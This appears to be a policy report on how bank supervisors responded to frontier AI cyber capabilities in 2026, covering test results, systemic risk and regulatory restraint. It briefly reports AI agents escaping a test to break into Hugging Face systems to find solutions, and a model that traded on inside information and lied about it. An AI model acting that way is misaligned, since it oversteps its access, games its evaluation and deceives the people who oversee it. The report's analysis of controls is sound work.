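# How financial supervisors respond to frontier AI risk

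## What bank supervisors do, and what frontier AI changed

Bank supervisors are public authorities that examine banks and can require them to correct weaknesses. Their oldest concern is whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to pay depositors who want to leave. In recent years they have also pressed banks on operational resilience, the ability to keep critical services running, or restore them, through a disruption such as a failed software update or a cyberattack. In 2026, frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, made operational resilience a top priority. Some of these models could find flaws in widely used software and exploit them in attacks with little human help, and supervisors began to treat such models as a threat to financial stability.

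Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and a working way to attack through it an exploit. A bank must fix a vulnerability between its discovery and its exploitation, a period called the remediation window. Much of the supervisors' worry about frontier AI is that this window is getting shorter.

### Who supervises banks, and with what force

Prudential supervisors do the day-to-day work. In the United States, three federal agencies share it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises most of the rest. Britain's supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, a little over a hundred, and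 leaves smaller ones to national authorities. Singapore and Hong Kong give the task to their monetary authorities, Canada to its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, and Australia to its Prudential Regulation Authority. Several of these supervisors are central banks or part of one, and central banks have a stake of their own because many of them run the systems through which banks settle large payments with each other.

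A second group of authorities watches the financial system as a whole. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together the central banks and supervisors of the European Union. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients must act on a recommendation or explain why they haven't. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has more power, because it can both make recommendations and direct British regulators to use certain tools.

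The international bodies have no legal power over any bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national authorities on behalf of the G20 countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agrees on minimum standards for banks, which its members then apply through their own law and practice. Both have their secretariats at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and also publishes research.

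What a supervisor publishes can bind a bank tightly or hardly at all, depending on the instrument.

| Instrument | Who uses it | What a bank faces if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Legislators, or a supervisor with power to make rules | A breach of law, with fines or other penalties |
| Supervisory expectation | A supervisor, under existing law | Questions from examiners, who may conclude that the bank falls short of the law behind the expectation |
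| Examination | A supervisor, one bank at a time | A finding to correct, then formal orders or limits on its business |
| Public warning | Any authority | No direct consequence |

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, is a binding rule. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) count it among the world's most comprehensive frameworks of its kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note. Expectations are less clear-cut. A supervisor tells banks what it wants to see under existing law without making a new rule. A bank that ignores an expectation has not yet broken any rule, but it will have to defend its decision at the next examination.

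It can even be hard to tell whether a document sets an expectation. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps its examiners assess how banks use generative AI and AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions using tools, with little human input. The framework does not cover attacks from outside. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC states that it creates neither requirements nor expectations. The article still advises banks to consider reviewing their AI uses, controls and supplier contracts. This advice is sensible because a bank that knows what examiners will look at has good reason to prepare, whatever the document's formal status.

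### From Mythos Preview to the Astra models

The AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for broad release. It gave access only to selected organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, and only for defensive work. But on 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public, and its cyber abilities turned out to be similar. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class with safeguards against misuse. A US export control cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models from 12 June until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of partners its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, sets out this chronology.

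Safeguards matter less once open models have similar abilities, because anyone can run those models without the developer's controls. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag holds, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026.

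Also in July, AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an internal test. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test's solutions. Crisanto and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that abilities measured in controlled tests carry over to real systems, though OpenAI had relaxed its normal safeguards and supplied substantial computing power.

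On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on its own risk scale, in its next model. When it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

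In mid-October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six unnamed people, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. On 1 December, AISI published test results for GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, that were well beyond any it had reported in spring.

### What the tests measured

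Two kinds of AISI test shaped the debate in spring. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to find and exploit one planted weakness to retrieve a hidden token. AISI has 95 such tasks in four grades of difficulty. *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin by BIS economists (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at the expert grade and GPT-5.5 in 71.4%. These tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many of them.

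AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 14 to 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all the steps in six of ten attempts, and an OpenAI model of the GPT-5.5 family did so in three of ten. Models from the end of 2025 completed about a third of the steps on average. Mythos Preview also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a power plant's control system, which the OpenAI model never completed.

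The ranges had no active defenders or realistic detection systems, and the tests did not strongly penalise models for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The ranges also had fewer machines, users and files than a real network. AISI kept its conclusion at the time suitably narrow, saying that the models could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once inside. Large banks would probably not describe their own systems that way.

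ExploitGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests a different skill. In each of its 898 cases, drawn from real-world vulnerabilities, an AI agent receives evidence of a particular flaw and has to produce a working exploit for it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases (17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%). Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model that could already find unknown flaws in complex software, succeeded in 15. So the jump in spring was more in exploiting flaws than in finding them. The benchmark doesn't test the rest of an attack, such as choosing a target and staying undetected.

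These figures are now out of date. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is only months older. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, another test of building exploits from known vulnerabilities. OpenAI then worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These are a developer's results about its own product, and they describe the model with the wider permissions that OpenAI gives to approved security users, so they carry less weight than an outside test.

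AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the outside test of 1 December, which used a cyber range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, that it was solved the first time AISI used it, and that the fastest solution took just over five hours.

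It is unclear how much these results show about a bank, and many of the reasons for doubt come from AISI itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and one of Windows' own protections was off. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security operations team.

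In other respects, the tests may understate what the models can do. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports Haigh's remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The evidence shows at most that current models can defeat good static defences when nobody is monitoring the network. That makes a bank's monitoring staff and systems more important than they were in April.

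The cost of an attack has also dropped. In July Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, for about 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 would cost about a fifth as much. In the Zero Energy test GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens and cost $168, or about $230 per 100 million. The estimate and the test result rest on different assumptions, so they can be compared only roughly, but neither suggests that cost will keep many attackers out.

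### From a faster attacker to a financial crisis

The argument that frontier AI threatens financial stability has several steps, because a more capable attacker is not enough on its own to bring down a financial system. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the last.

The first link is time, because defenders have long relied on the delay between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. A researcher who finds a serious flaw customarily tells the software's maker first and allows as much as 90 days for a repair before publishing. Even after that, skilled people used to need a good while to build an exploit that worked against a particular organisation. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers", as current models can reportedly shorten the whole sequence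 to well under a day. When the maker releases a repair, known as a patch, it also shows attackers where the flaw lies. Attackers can then have a working exploit before a bank has finished testing the patch, a period the ESRB calls an unpatchable window.

The number of flaws compounds the problem. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven newly published critical vulnerabilities a day in a US government database in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and mid-May 2026. They caution that the count also grows with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws, and seven weeks is a short period. Still, banks decide what to fix first by assessing each vulnerability separately, which works better for a few vulnerabilities than for many. Organisations were falling behind even before Mythos Preview. According to the telecoms company Verizon,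 whose figures Crisanto and colleagues cite, they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US cyber security agency ranked as critical in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier.

The second link is that banks share operating systems, cloud platforms and open-source components, so one flaw can make many of them vulnerable at once. Adrian and colleagues distinguish this from third-party concentration, where many banks buy core services from the same few suppliers and an outage at one supplier disrupts its customers even if their own systems are sound. Authorities can see only some of these dependencies. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB points out that the register might not capture dependencies further down the supply chain, and that some firms are exempt.

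When institutions share dependencies, incidents that would otherwise be separate happen at the same time. According to the ESRB, financial stability has so far relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping, and on the high cost of coordinating an attack on many institutions. Cheap automation weakens both protections. An outage is most serious in market infrastructure, meaning the payment, clearing and settlement systems that all banks use and cannot easily replace. Adrian and colleagues cite the outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a technical fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023. Neither was an attack and neither led to a crisis, but both disruptions spread to core markets.

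Defenders can also cause damage themselves. If a bank installs a patch at once, it risks breaking a system that millions of people use, but it stays open to attack for as long as it spends testing. European rules on testing and change management favour caution, and the ESRB concedes that they can slow down defence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that this cost the Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. If banks patch critical systems every few days, under pressure, there will be many more chances for that kind of accident. Automatic responses to intruders involve a similar trade-off, because they cut short an intruder's time in the system but may shut down a working service.

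The last link is confidence, because depositors who cannot reach their money, or who hear that others cannot, may move it somewhere that seems safer, turning a technical failure into a funding problem. The ESRB expects repeated disruptions to have this effect even when each is temporary. Adrian and colleagues add that AI-made disinformation and impersonation could feed a panic in markets already under stress. To illustrate a gradual loss of confidence, the ESRB sketched a scenario in which criminals use frontier models to attack smaller banks and crypto firms. Losses are mostly bearable and only one bank fails badly enough for the authorities to wind it up, but several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage and people lose trust in that part of the market. The ESRB attaches no probability to this or to its graver scenarios, and it acknowledges that most cyber incidents in finance have stayed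 local. The step from outage to panic is therefore supported by reasoning and analogies with accidents, while the evidence for the shrinking window is closer to measurement.

From these links, the ESRB concluded that frontier AI structurally increases systemic cyber risk (the risk that trouble at one firm or shared supplier disrupts the whole financial system), and that no fully effective framework for reducing this risk exists. It found that attackers gain more than defenders, and that large institutions cope better than small ones because much of the cost of defence is the same whatever a bank's size. It also found that countries hosting the leading developers have an advantage over the European Union, which cannot count on access to their models.

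### The sceptics' case, and what defenders gain

In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations still began through four familiar routes, according to the NCSC's annual review: internet-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts and remote access services. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes the centre's head, Richard Horne, who blames years of neglected technology and missing basic protections. Sceptics of the Mythos alarm, whose arguments Crisanto and colleagues summarise, add that an exploit is only one part of an attack. They argue that the intruder still has to choose a target, obtain and keep access and avoid detection, and that weak authentication and known but unpatched flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. Some also suspect a sales motive, because a developer's warnings about its product's capabilities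 also advertise them.

An attack on the Mexican government fits this reading well. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person broke into nine agencies and took data on up to 195 million people. The attacker used two commercial AI models, neither in the Mythos class, for much of the technical work. The security firm that investigated found that standard controls such as patching could have addressed many of the flaws involved.

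The sceptics are right that attackers most often get in through known, unpatched flaws, but this makes a model that quickly turns such flaws into exploits, the skill ExploitGym measures, more dangerous. In Verizon's data, unpatched software became the most common way in for the first time, at 31% of breaches, while abuse of stolen credentials fell to 13%. Those figures mostly predate Mythos Preview, and the NCSC's year ended before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so neither source can establish what the newest models have changed. The NCSC accepts both that old weaknesses persist and that the threat has become more urgent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) it judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

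Defenders have used the same tools. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and Cloudflare, an internet services company with early access, reported about 2,000 bugs, some 400 of them serious. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that attackers and defenders both gain because each stage of an attack produces logs and error messages that a model can use to check at once whether it has succeeded, and a defender's model can learn from the same signals. Banks already use AI to spot intrusions, sort alerts and check code.

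Flaws have to be fixed once they are found, however, and Anthropic said in spring that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Defenders also have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore think the balance may tip towards attackers even if both sides adopt the new models at the same pace. They also think banks left to themselves will probably search too little for flaws in shared software, because a bank that finds one pays for the search, while every other user benefits.

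The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, though it does not say how long that will last. In the longer term it expects defence to win, as it says has happened with earlier technologies. Authorities differ more on what follows from this. The ESRB sees a structural change that existing frameworks cannot fully contain, while Crisanto and colleagues hold that the foundations of cyber resilience have not changed and that banks must carry out established practices much faster. Haigh said much the same of his own advice in December, that only the urgency was new. A supervisor who accepts this second view has little reason to write new rules and strong reason to check whether banks follow the existing ones quickly enough.

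## Why supervisors rely mostly on existing rules

Most bank supervisors act on this second view. They have written few new rules about AI and have told banks to meet the existing ones faster. Regulatory restraint is the practice of choosing not to write AI-specific rules while existing rules are adequate. No authority appears to have published principles under that name, so supervisors' reasoning has to be drawn from speeches, letters and guidance.

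Supervisors rely mostly on existing rules to deal with two different problems. Outsiders may use AI to attack a bank, and a bank's own AI may make bad decisions or do things that nobody authorised. The case for relying on existing rules is stronger for outside attacks, and many disagreements about it come from treating the two problems as one.

### The reasons for restraint

A rule that requires a bank to fix serious flaws promptly applies whether a person or a model finds the flaw. International standards already contain many such rules. Crisanto and colleagues explain that under the Basel Committee's 2021 principles, banks should identify their critical operations and map the systems and suppliers behind them. Banks should also have documented policies on patching, access controls, sharing threat information and regular testing. Similar guidance for payment and clearing systems dates from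 2016. These texts cover much of what a bank would do against an AI-driven attack, although they were not written with frontier AI in mind.

Existing rules fit a bank's own AI less closely. *Humans Keeping AI In Check*, a 2021 BIS paper, concluded that existing requirements on governance, risk management and modelling generally covered the principles that authorities wanted for AI, such as reliability, accountability and fairness. The main difference was that the AI principles put more emphasis on human responsibility. But the paper noted growing calls for more concrete guidance, and it appeared years before banks had AI agents that could act on their own.

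Another reason is that detailed rules would date quickly. In a 2024 speech described in Mondaq's *AI And Financial Stability*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that technology-neutral rules set the outcome a bank must achieve, so they last longer and don't require "perfect foresight on the part of regulators" about how technology will develop.

In July 2026, the FSB published draft practices for firms adopting AI, which advised them to treat AI as "synthetic employees". By October it had dropped the idea and warned instead that AI agents do not reason like humans, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Drafts are supposed to change after consultation, so this doesn't prove that rules can't keep up. But a supervisor who had put the July wording into a binding rule would have needed to amend it within three months.

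Supervisors also want banks to be free to adopt AI defences. In the same October report, the FSB listed a weaker ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of *not* adopting AI. Before Mythos Preview, 37% of respondents to a Bank of England survey that Breeden cited already used AI against cyberattacks. A rule that made a person approve every action of a defensive system, for example, would slow it down considerably. The ESRB admits that European rules on testing can also slow down defence.

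Economic growth is another motive for relying on existing rules, largely separate from whether those rules cover the risk. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, considers its existing rules sufficient and plans no AI-specific ones at present. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that the FCA also sees this as the best way to support British growth and competitiveness. In the United States, The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* attributes the light-touch approach to the Trump administration's wish to dominate AI, but says the arrival of Mythos made the administration more cautious. An authority with this motive might keep relying on existing rules even if its other reasons for doing so weakened.

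### What authorities did after Mythos Preview

The Financial Stability Institute's September 2026 paper provides the broadest evidence that restraint is common practice. Crisanto and colleagues found authorities "converging on a pragmatic response" of reinforcing existing frameworks for cyber risk and operational resilience, and adapting what they expect of banks to a faster threat. The paper lists the responses of selected authorities in eleven jurisdictions, which are summarised here.

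| Jurisdiction | Authorities | Form of the response | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Prudential Regulation Authority, Securities and Investments Commission | Letters to industry, roundtables, a checklist for boards | Respond more urgently and strengthen basic cyber controls |
| Canada | Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Two technology risk bulletins | Points to consider for stronger operational resilience |
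| European Union | ECB, ESRB | Letter to bank chief executives, public warning | Find even minor flaws with existing AI tools; update resilience plans |
| Germany | BaFin | New division for short, targeted IT inspections | Patch faster |
| Hong Kong | Monetary Authority | Circular, task force | Review defences on the assumption that attacks come at machine speed |
| Japan | Financial Services Agency, Bank of Japan | Formal request to firms, public-private meeting | Take short-term measures against the changed threat |
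| Singapore | Monetary Authority | Task force with the banks' association | Share information and develop guidance on detection and response |
| South Africa | Reserve Bank | Communication to industry | Monitor continuously; involve boards and senior managers |
| Spain | Bank of Spain | Statement in its financial stability report | Tighten quality control of new software and react faster to flaws |
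| United Kingdom | Bank of England, Prudential Regulation Authority, FCA, Treasury | Joint statement, FCA review of several firms | Act on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, protection and recovery |
| United States | Federal Reserve | Speeches and testimony | Follow developments, talk to banks of all sizes and review the regulatory approach |

None of these entries is a new binding rule, and most are supervisory expectations or something weaker. The American entry is unusual because the Federal Reserve addressed most of its advice to supervisors rather than banks.

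The finding is a solid description of what these authorities did between April and September, but weaker evidence that they were right. The Financial Stability Institute exists to serve supervisors, and its authors thank the authorities covered in the paper for their comments. The authorities may also have made similar choices because they faced similar constraints, since a letter takes weeks to write and a new rule can take years.

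Crisanto and colleagues call for authorities to close the remaining gaps in existing frameworks for frontier AI. For banks that give AI more autonomy, they also want "targeted additions": an inventory of AI systems, logs of what those systems do, limits on the tools and data they can reach, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent. They argue that these additions belong in a bank's normal risk management and do not require a separate set of AI regulations.

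Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026) takes almost the opposite view, describing 2026 as a decisive shift from voluntary principles to binding legal duties, closer scrutiny and a real prospect of enforcement. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the law firm writes mainly about how banks use AI in credit decisions, insurance or customer service, where the European Union has passed a general AI law, while Crisanto and colleagues write mainly about attacks from outside. Both also observe that scrutiny is growing in places that have no new law.

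### The American case

US supervisors have taken restraint as far as removing some types of AI from existing guidance. Banks use mathematical models to set prices, approve loans and measure risk. Guidance on model risk, the danger that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it, covers how banks should test and oversee these models. On 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a revised version that does not apply to generative AI or AI agents. It still applies to traditional models and basic AI applications.

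Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the change in a speech published on 1 May, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2026). She said supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new, rapidly changing technologies may need a different approach. She expects "other risk-management and governance practices" to guide banks that adopt generative AI. She also called the agencies' guidance on suppliers vague in scope, and said they were simplifying it so that it would not deter banks from using new tools.

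Oddly, the most capable AI systems fall outside guidance that still covers simpler ones. There is a technical case for excluding them, because the usual checks compare a model's predictions with known outcomes, and an agent that writes code or answers customers often has no single correct output to compare. But the exclusion leaves open which guidance should apply to these systems instead. In the same speech, Bowman was still asking which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI.

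British authorities also preferred technology-neutral rules but took the opposite approach to AI. The Bank of England issued principles for model risk in 2023 that, according to Solicitors Journal, deliberately included factors relevant to AI models. A supervisor can therefore exercise restraint either by applying an existing framework to AI or by excluding AI from it, though excluding AI leaves more for other measures to cover.

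In April, the American agencies also announced a request for information, a formal call for comments that often comes before new guidance. Its status is unclear. Bowman stressed in speeches in May and July how much the Federal Reserve needs feedback from industry, but did not mention the request in either. Meanwhile, the OCC has begun to fill the gap for its own banks. The framework it gave its examiners in November has a component called "model risk management extensions".

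Instead of detailed rules, Bowman wants supervision tailored to the bank and how it uses AI. In another speech, *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), given at an FSB event in July, she said that supervisors should be less strict about lower-risk uses of AI, and that what suits a large bank with complex systems doesn't suit a small one. She also said the FSB's draft practices were "not the only way" to use AI responsibly and invited firms to point out where they were too prescriptive.

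On 29 September she spoke about defence at a workshop for community banks. According to 鲍's report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储鲍曼：AI对银行业机遇与风险并存，美联储敦促加强系统安全防护*, she asked for familiar measures: an up-to-date list of systems, log-in methods that resist phishing, tight control of access, and sound procedures for finding and patching flaws. She wanted boards and senior managers to take an active part, but acknowledged that the preparations can be a heavy burden for a small bank. The report also mentions her earlier view that the Federal Reserve should not intervene too much in banks' business on matters such as AI. It cites Bloomberg as reporting that regulators had paused some cyber-related examinations to give banks time to deal with weaknesses that the newest models had exposed.

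American supervisors have held back from writing rules, but they are increasingly asking banks about their practices. In October, Anand and colleagues reported that the three federal agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and how a bank can shut an agent down. Asking lets the agencies gather information without committing to a standard, though a bank may reasonably be unsure which answers would satisfy them.

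### Where the guidance is more formal

The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in October 2026 by issuing non-binding guidelines on the responsible use of AI. Financial firms can adopt different approaches in proportion to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for 'responsible use' of AI* (2026). A firm that departs from the guidelines commits no offence, but the authority can count the departure against the firm when assessing its risks. The authority imposes binding duties through separate instruments called notices.

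Singapore's approach therefore differs only modestly from Washington's. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Federal Reserve both favour proportionate, flexible supervision. Bowman started the FSB's work on AI practices, and she credited an official of the Singapore authority with leading the group that wrote the report. But Singapore has given its banks a text specifically about AI that supervisors can hold them to in discussions, while the Federal Reserve has mostly addressed AI in speeches.

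The European Union's DORA is a regulation that binds financial firms directly in every member state. It covers technology risk management, incident reporting, resilience testing and control of suppliers. The Union adopted it in 2022, well before Mythos Preview, to deal with technology risk of every kind. Nobody had to write a new rule for frontier AI, which is why Crisanto and colleagues can cite DORA as part of Europe's response. DORA therefore supports one part of the case for restraint, that a general rule can cover a new threat. It gives less support to the idea that rules should be light, since it is detailed and firms can face penalties under it.

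The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the real exception to this restraint, because it is both binding and specific to AI. But legislators wrote it for the whole economy, so bank supervisors have to work out how it applies to finance. Officials of the European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for banks in the Union, told The Business Times that they were meeting national authorities to make sure people check AI-supported decisions, such as credit assessments, at several points. These checks would not stop an intruder from breaking into a bank's systems.

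In Britain, UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, reported in July that the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority had confirmed plans to consult formally on how banks manage cyber and technology risk, and that the consultation would consider frontier AI. The consultation itself is not binding, and it may lead to rules or only to a statement of expectations. For now, the joint statement of May 2026 sets expectations for British banks under existing law.

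The plan to consult still suggests that officials do not think the existing texts are entirely clear. The Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank had already named four areas of their framework that might need clarification for AI: data management, model risk, governance, and operational resilience together with suppliers. Sources also told Anand and colleagues that more formal guidance was likely in some jurisdictions.

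### Objections to restraint

Without an AI rule to follow, a bank has to guess what its examiner will accept. Chris Stanley writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that regulators have signalled that AI moves too fast for definitive guidance, yet banks still have to face the risks. The OCC's framework for examiners does not remove the uncertainty, because it sets no formal expectations. International banks have a further difficulty because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, authorities agree on substance but put their demands in different legal forms.

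Supporters of restraint reply that banks' duties are already clear. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. This reply is mostly convincing for attacks from outside, since banks don't need new guidance to know they should patch their software. But they don't know how quickly they need to do it. The responses in the Financial Stability Institute's table repeatedly call for speed, but none gives a deadline in days or hours. An industry group in Britain expects the time for repairs to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours, but its guidance is voluntary. Banks are even less certain what is expected for their own AI agents, because practice is newer and the American agencies have removed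 one of the obvious reference points.

Leaving more to judgement also makes uneven examinations more likely. Two examiners can look at the same patching record and reach different conclusions, and a bank has no precise rule to cite in its defence. American officials say they are working on this. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, listed clearer expectations and more consistency across examination teams among his aims (OCC, 2026). Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve plans to organise supervision by five regions, each with one accountable leader, instead of by its twelve districts. Because examiners will stay where they are and keep their current banks, the law firm expects the practical effect to depend on how decisions move up the hierarchy and how teams coordinate.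 Reorganising the Federal Reserve also can't remove differences between the three agencies.

A more troubling precedent is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. According to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman told an audience in Bangkok in October that supervisors knew about the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed. They had issued 54 formal findings since 2019, but none dealt with those core risks. Bowman concludes that supervisors should issue fewer findings, concentrate on material risks and make clear who decides. Her conclusion is consistent with restraint in making new rules, because the supervisors she describes did not act on what they knew, and another rule might only have led to another finding.

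The same history also shows that restraint works only if supervisors examine banks well and act in time. If they pause cyber examinations, even for the good reason of freeing a bank's security staff to fix flaws, they temporarily give up the tool that was supposed to make new rules unnecessary. Bowman's emphasis on "material financial risk" creates a similar risk, because some examiners may take the phrase to mean only bad loans and falling bond prices. In Bangkok she defined material risks more broadly, as those that affect a bank's safety and soundness or financial stability. A serious cyber weakness clearly fits that definition, but examiners have to treat it as a material risk.

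Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann raise a deeper objection in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) has to get another (the agent) to act in its interest. In traditional supervision, the supervisor is the principal and the bank is the agent. Fines, damage to reputation and the loss of bonuses give bankers reasons to behave. When a bank hands decisions to AI, there is a second principal-agent problem, because the bank must also control its AI. Penalties don't deter an algorithm, and the bank often can't explain how its AI reaches a decision. Telling the system to obey the law may not be enough either. They cite an experiment in which a language model instructed to comply with securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it.

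A supervisor can answer that fines need to deter only the bank, not the AI. The bank chooses which accounts, data and tools an agent can reach, and it can limit these without understanding how the model works. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the OCC gives its examiners a similar example, in which a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The logs, approvals and stop mechanisms that Crisanto and colleagues recommend follow the same logic.

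This answer works better for actions that can wait for approval than for those that must happen quickly, such as a defensive agent blocking an intruder or a treasury system moving cash during a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that competition pushes banks to give AI more autonomy, because those that hold back risk losing market share. An individual bank may then lose business by setting strict limits, even if all banks would be safer with them. This is a standard argument for a common rule, and supervisors have not fully answered it.

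Danielsson and Uthemann want supervisors to build their own AI capabilities, connect them directly to banks' systems, track which AI each bank uses and who supplies it, and set up emergency lending that can start automatically. They doubt that most authorities could pay for their own high-end AI, and suggest working with domestic suppliers. They do not recommend a long AI rulebook, so their argument counts mainly against supervisors who keep both the old rules and the old methods. Crisanto and colleagues, who support restraint, also ask authorities to invest in expertise.

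Existing rules may also fall short because some contain numbers chosen when finance moved more slowly. The liquidity coverage ratio, an international standard, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that it may not give the intended protection once AI manages banks' cash. In November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that legitimate AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Supervisors can address this without an AI-specific regime, but they do have to change the numbers or deadlines in existing rules.

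In the same 2024 speech in which she defended technology-neutral rules, Breeden said that experience in other industries shows how hard it is to deal with a technology's risks after its use has reached systemic scale. She wanted authorities to keep checking that their frameworks were sufficient, and accepted that they might need to intervene at the level of the whole system. By that standard, Britain's consultation comes rather late, because the Bank of England confirmed it three months after Mythos Preview arrived.

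## What supervisors ask of bank boards

There are few new rules to follow, so each bank has to decide how fast to fix security flaws, how much to spend on fixing them, and which services to close rather than leave open to attack. Supervisors want the board to make these decisions, or at least to decide who makes them and within what limits.

### Why supervisors address the board

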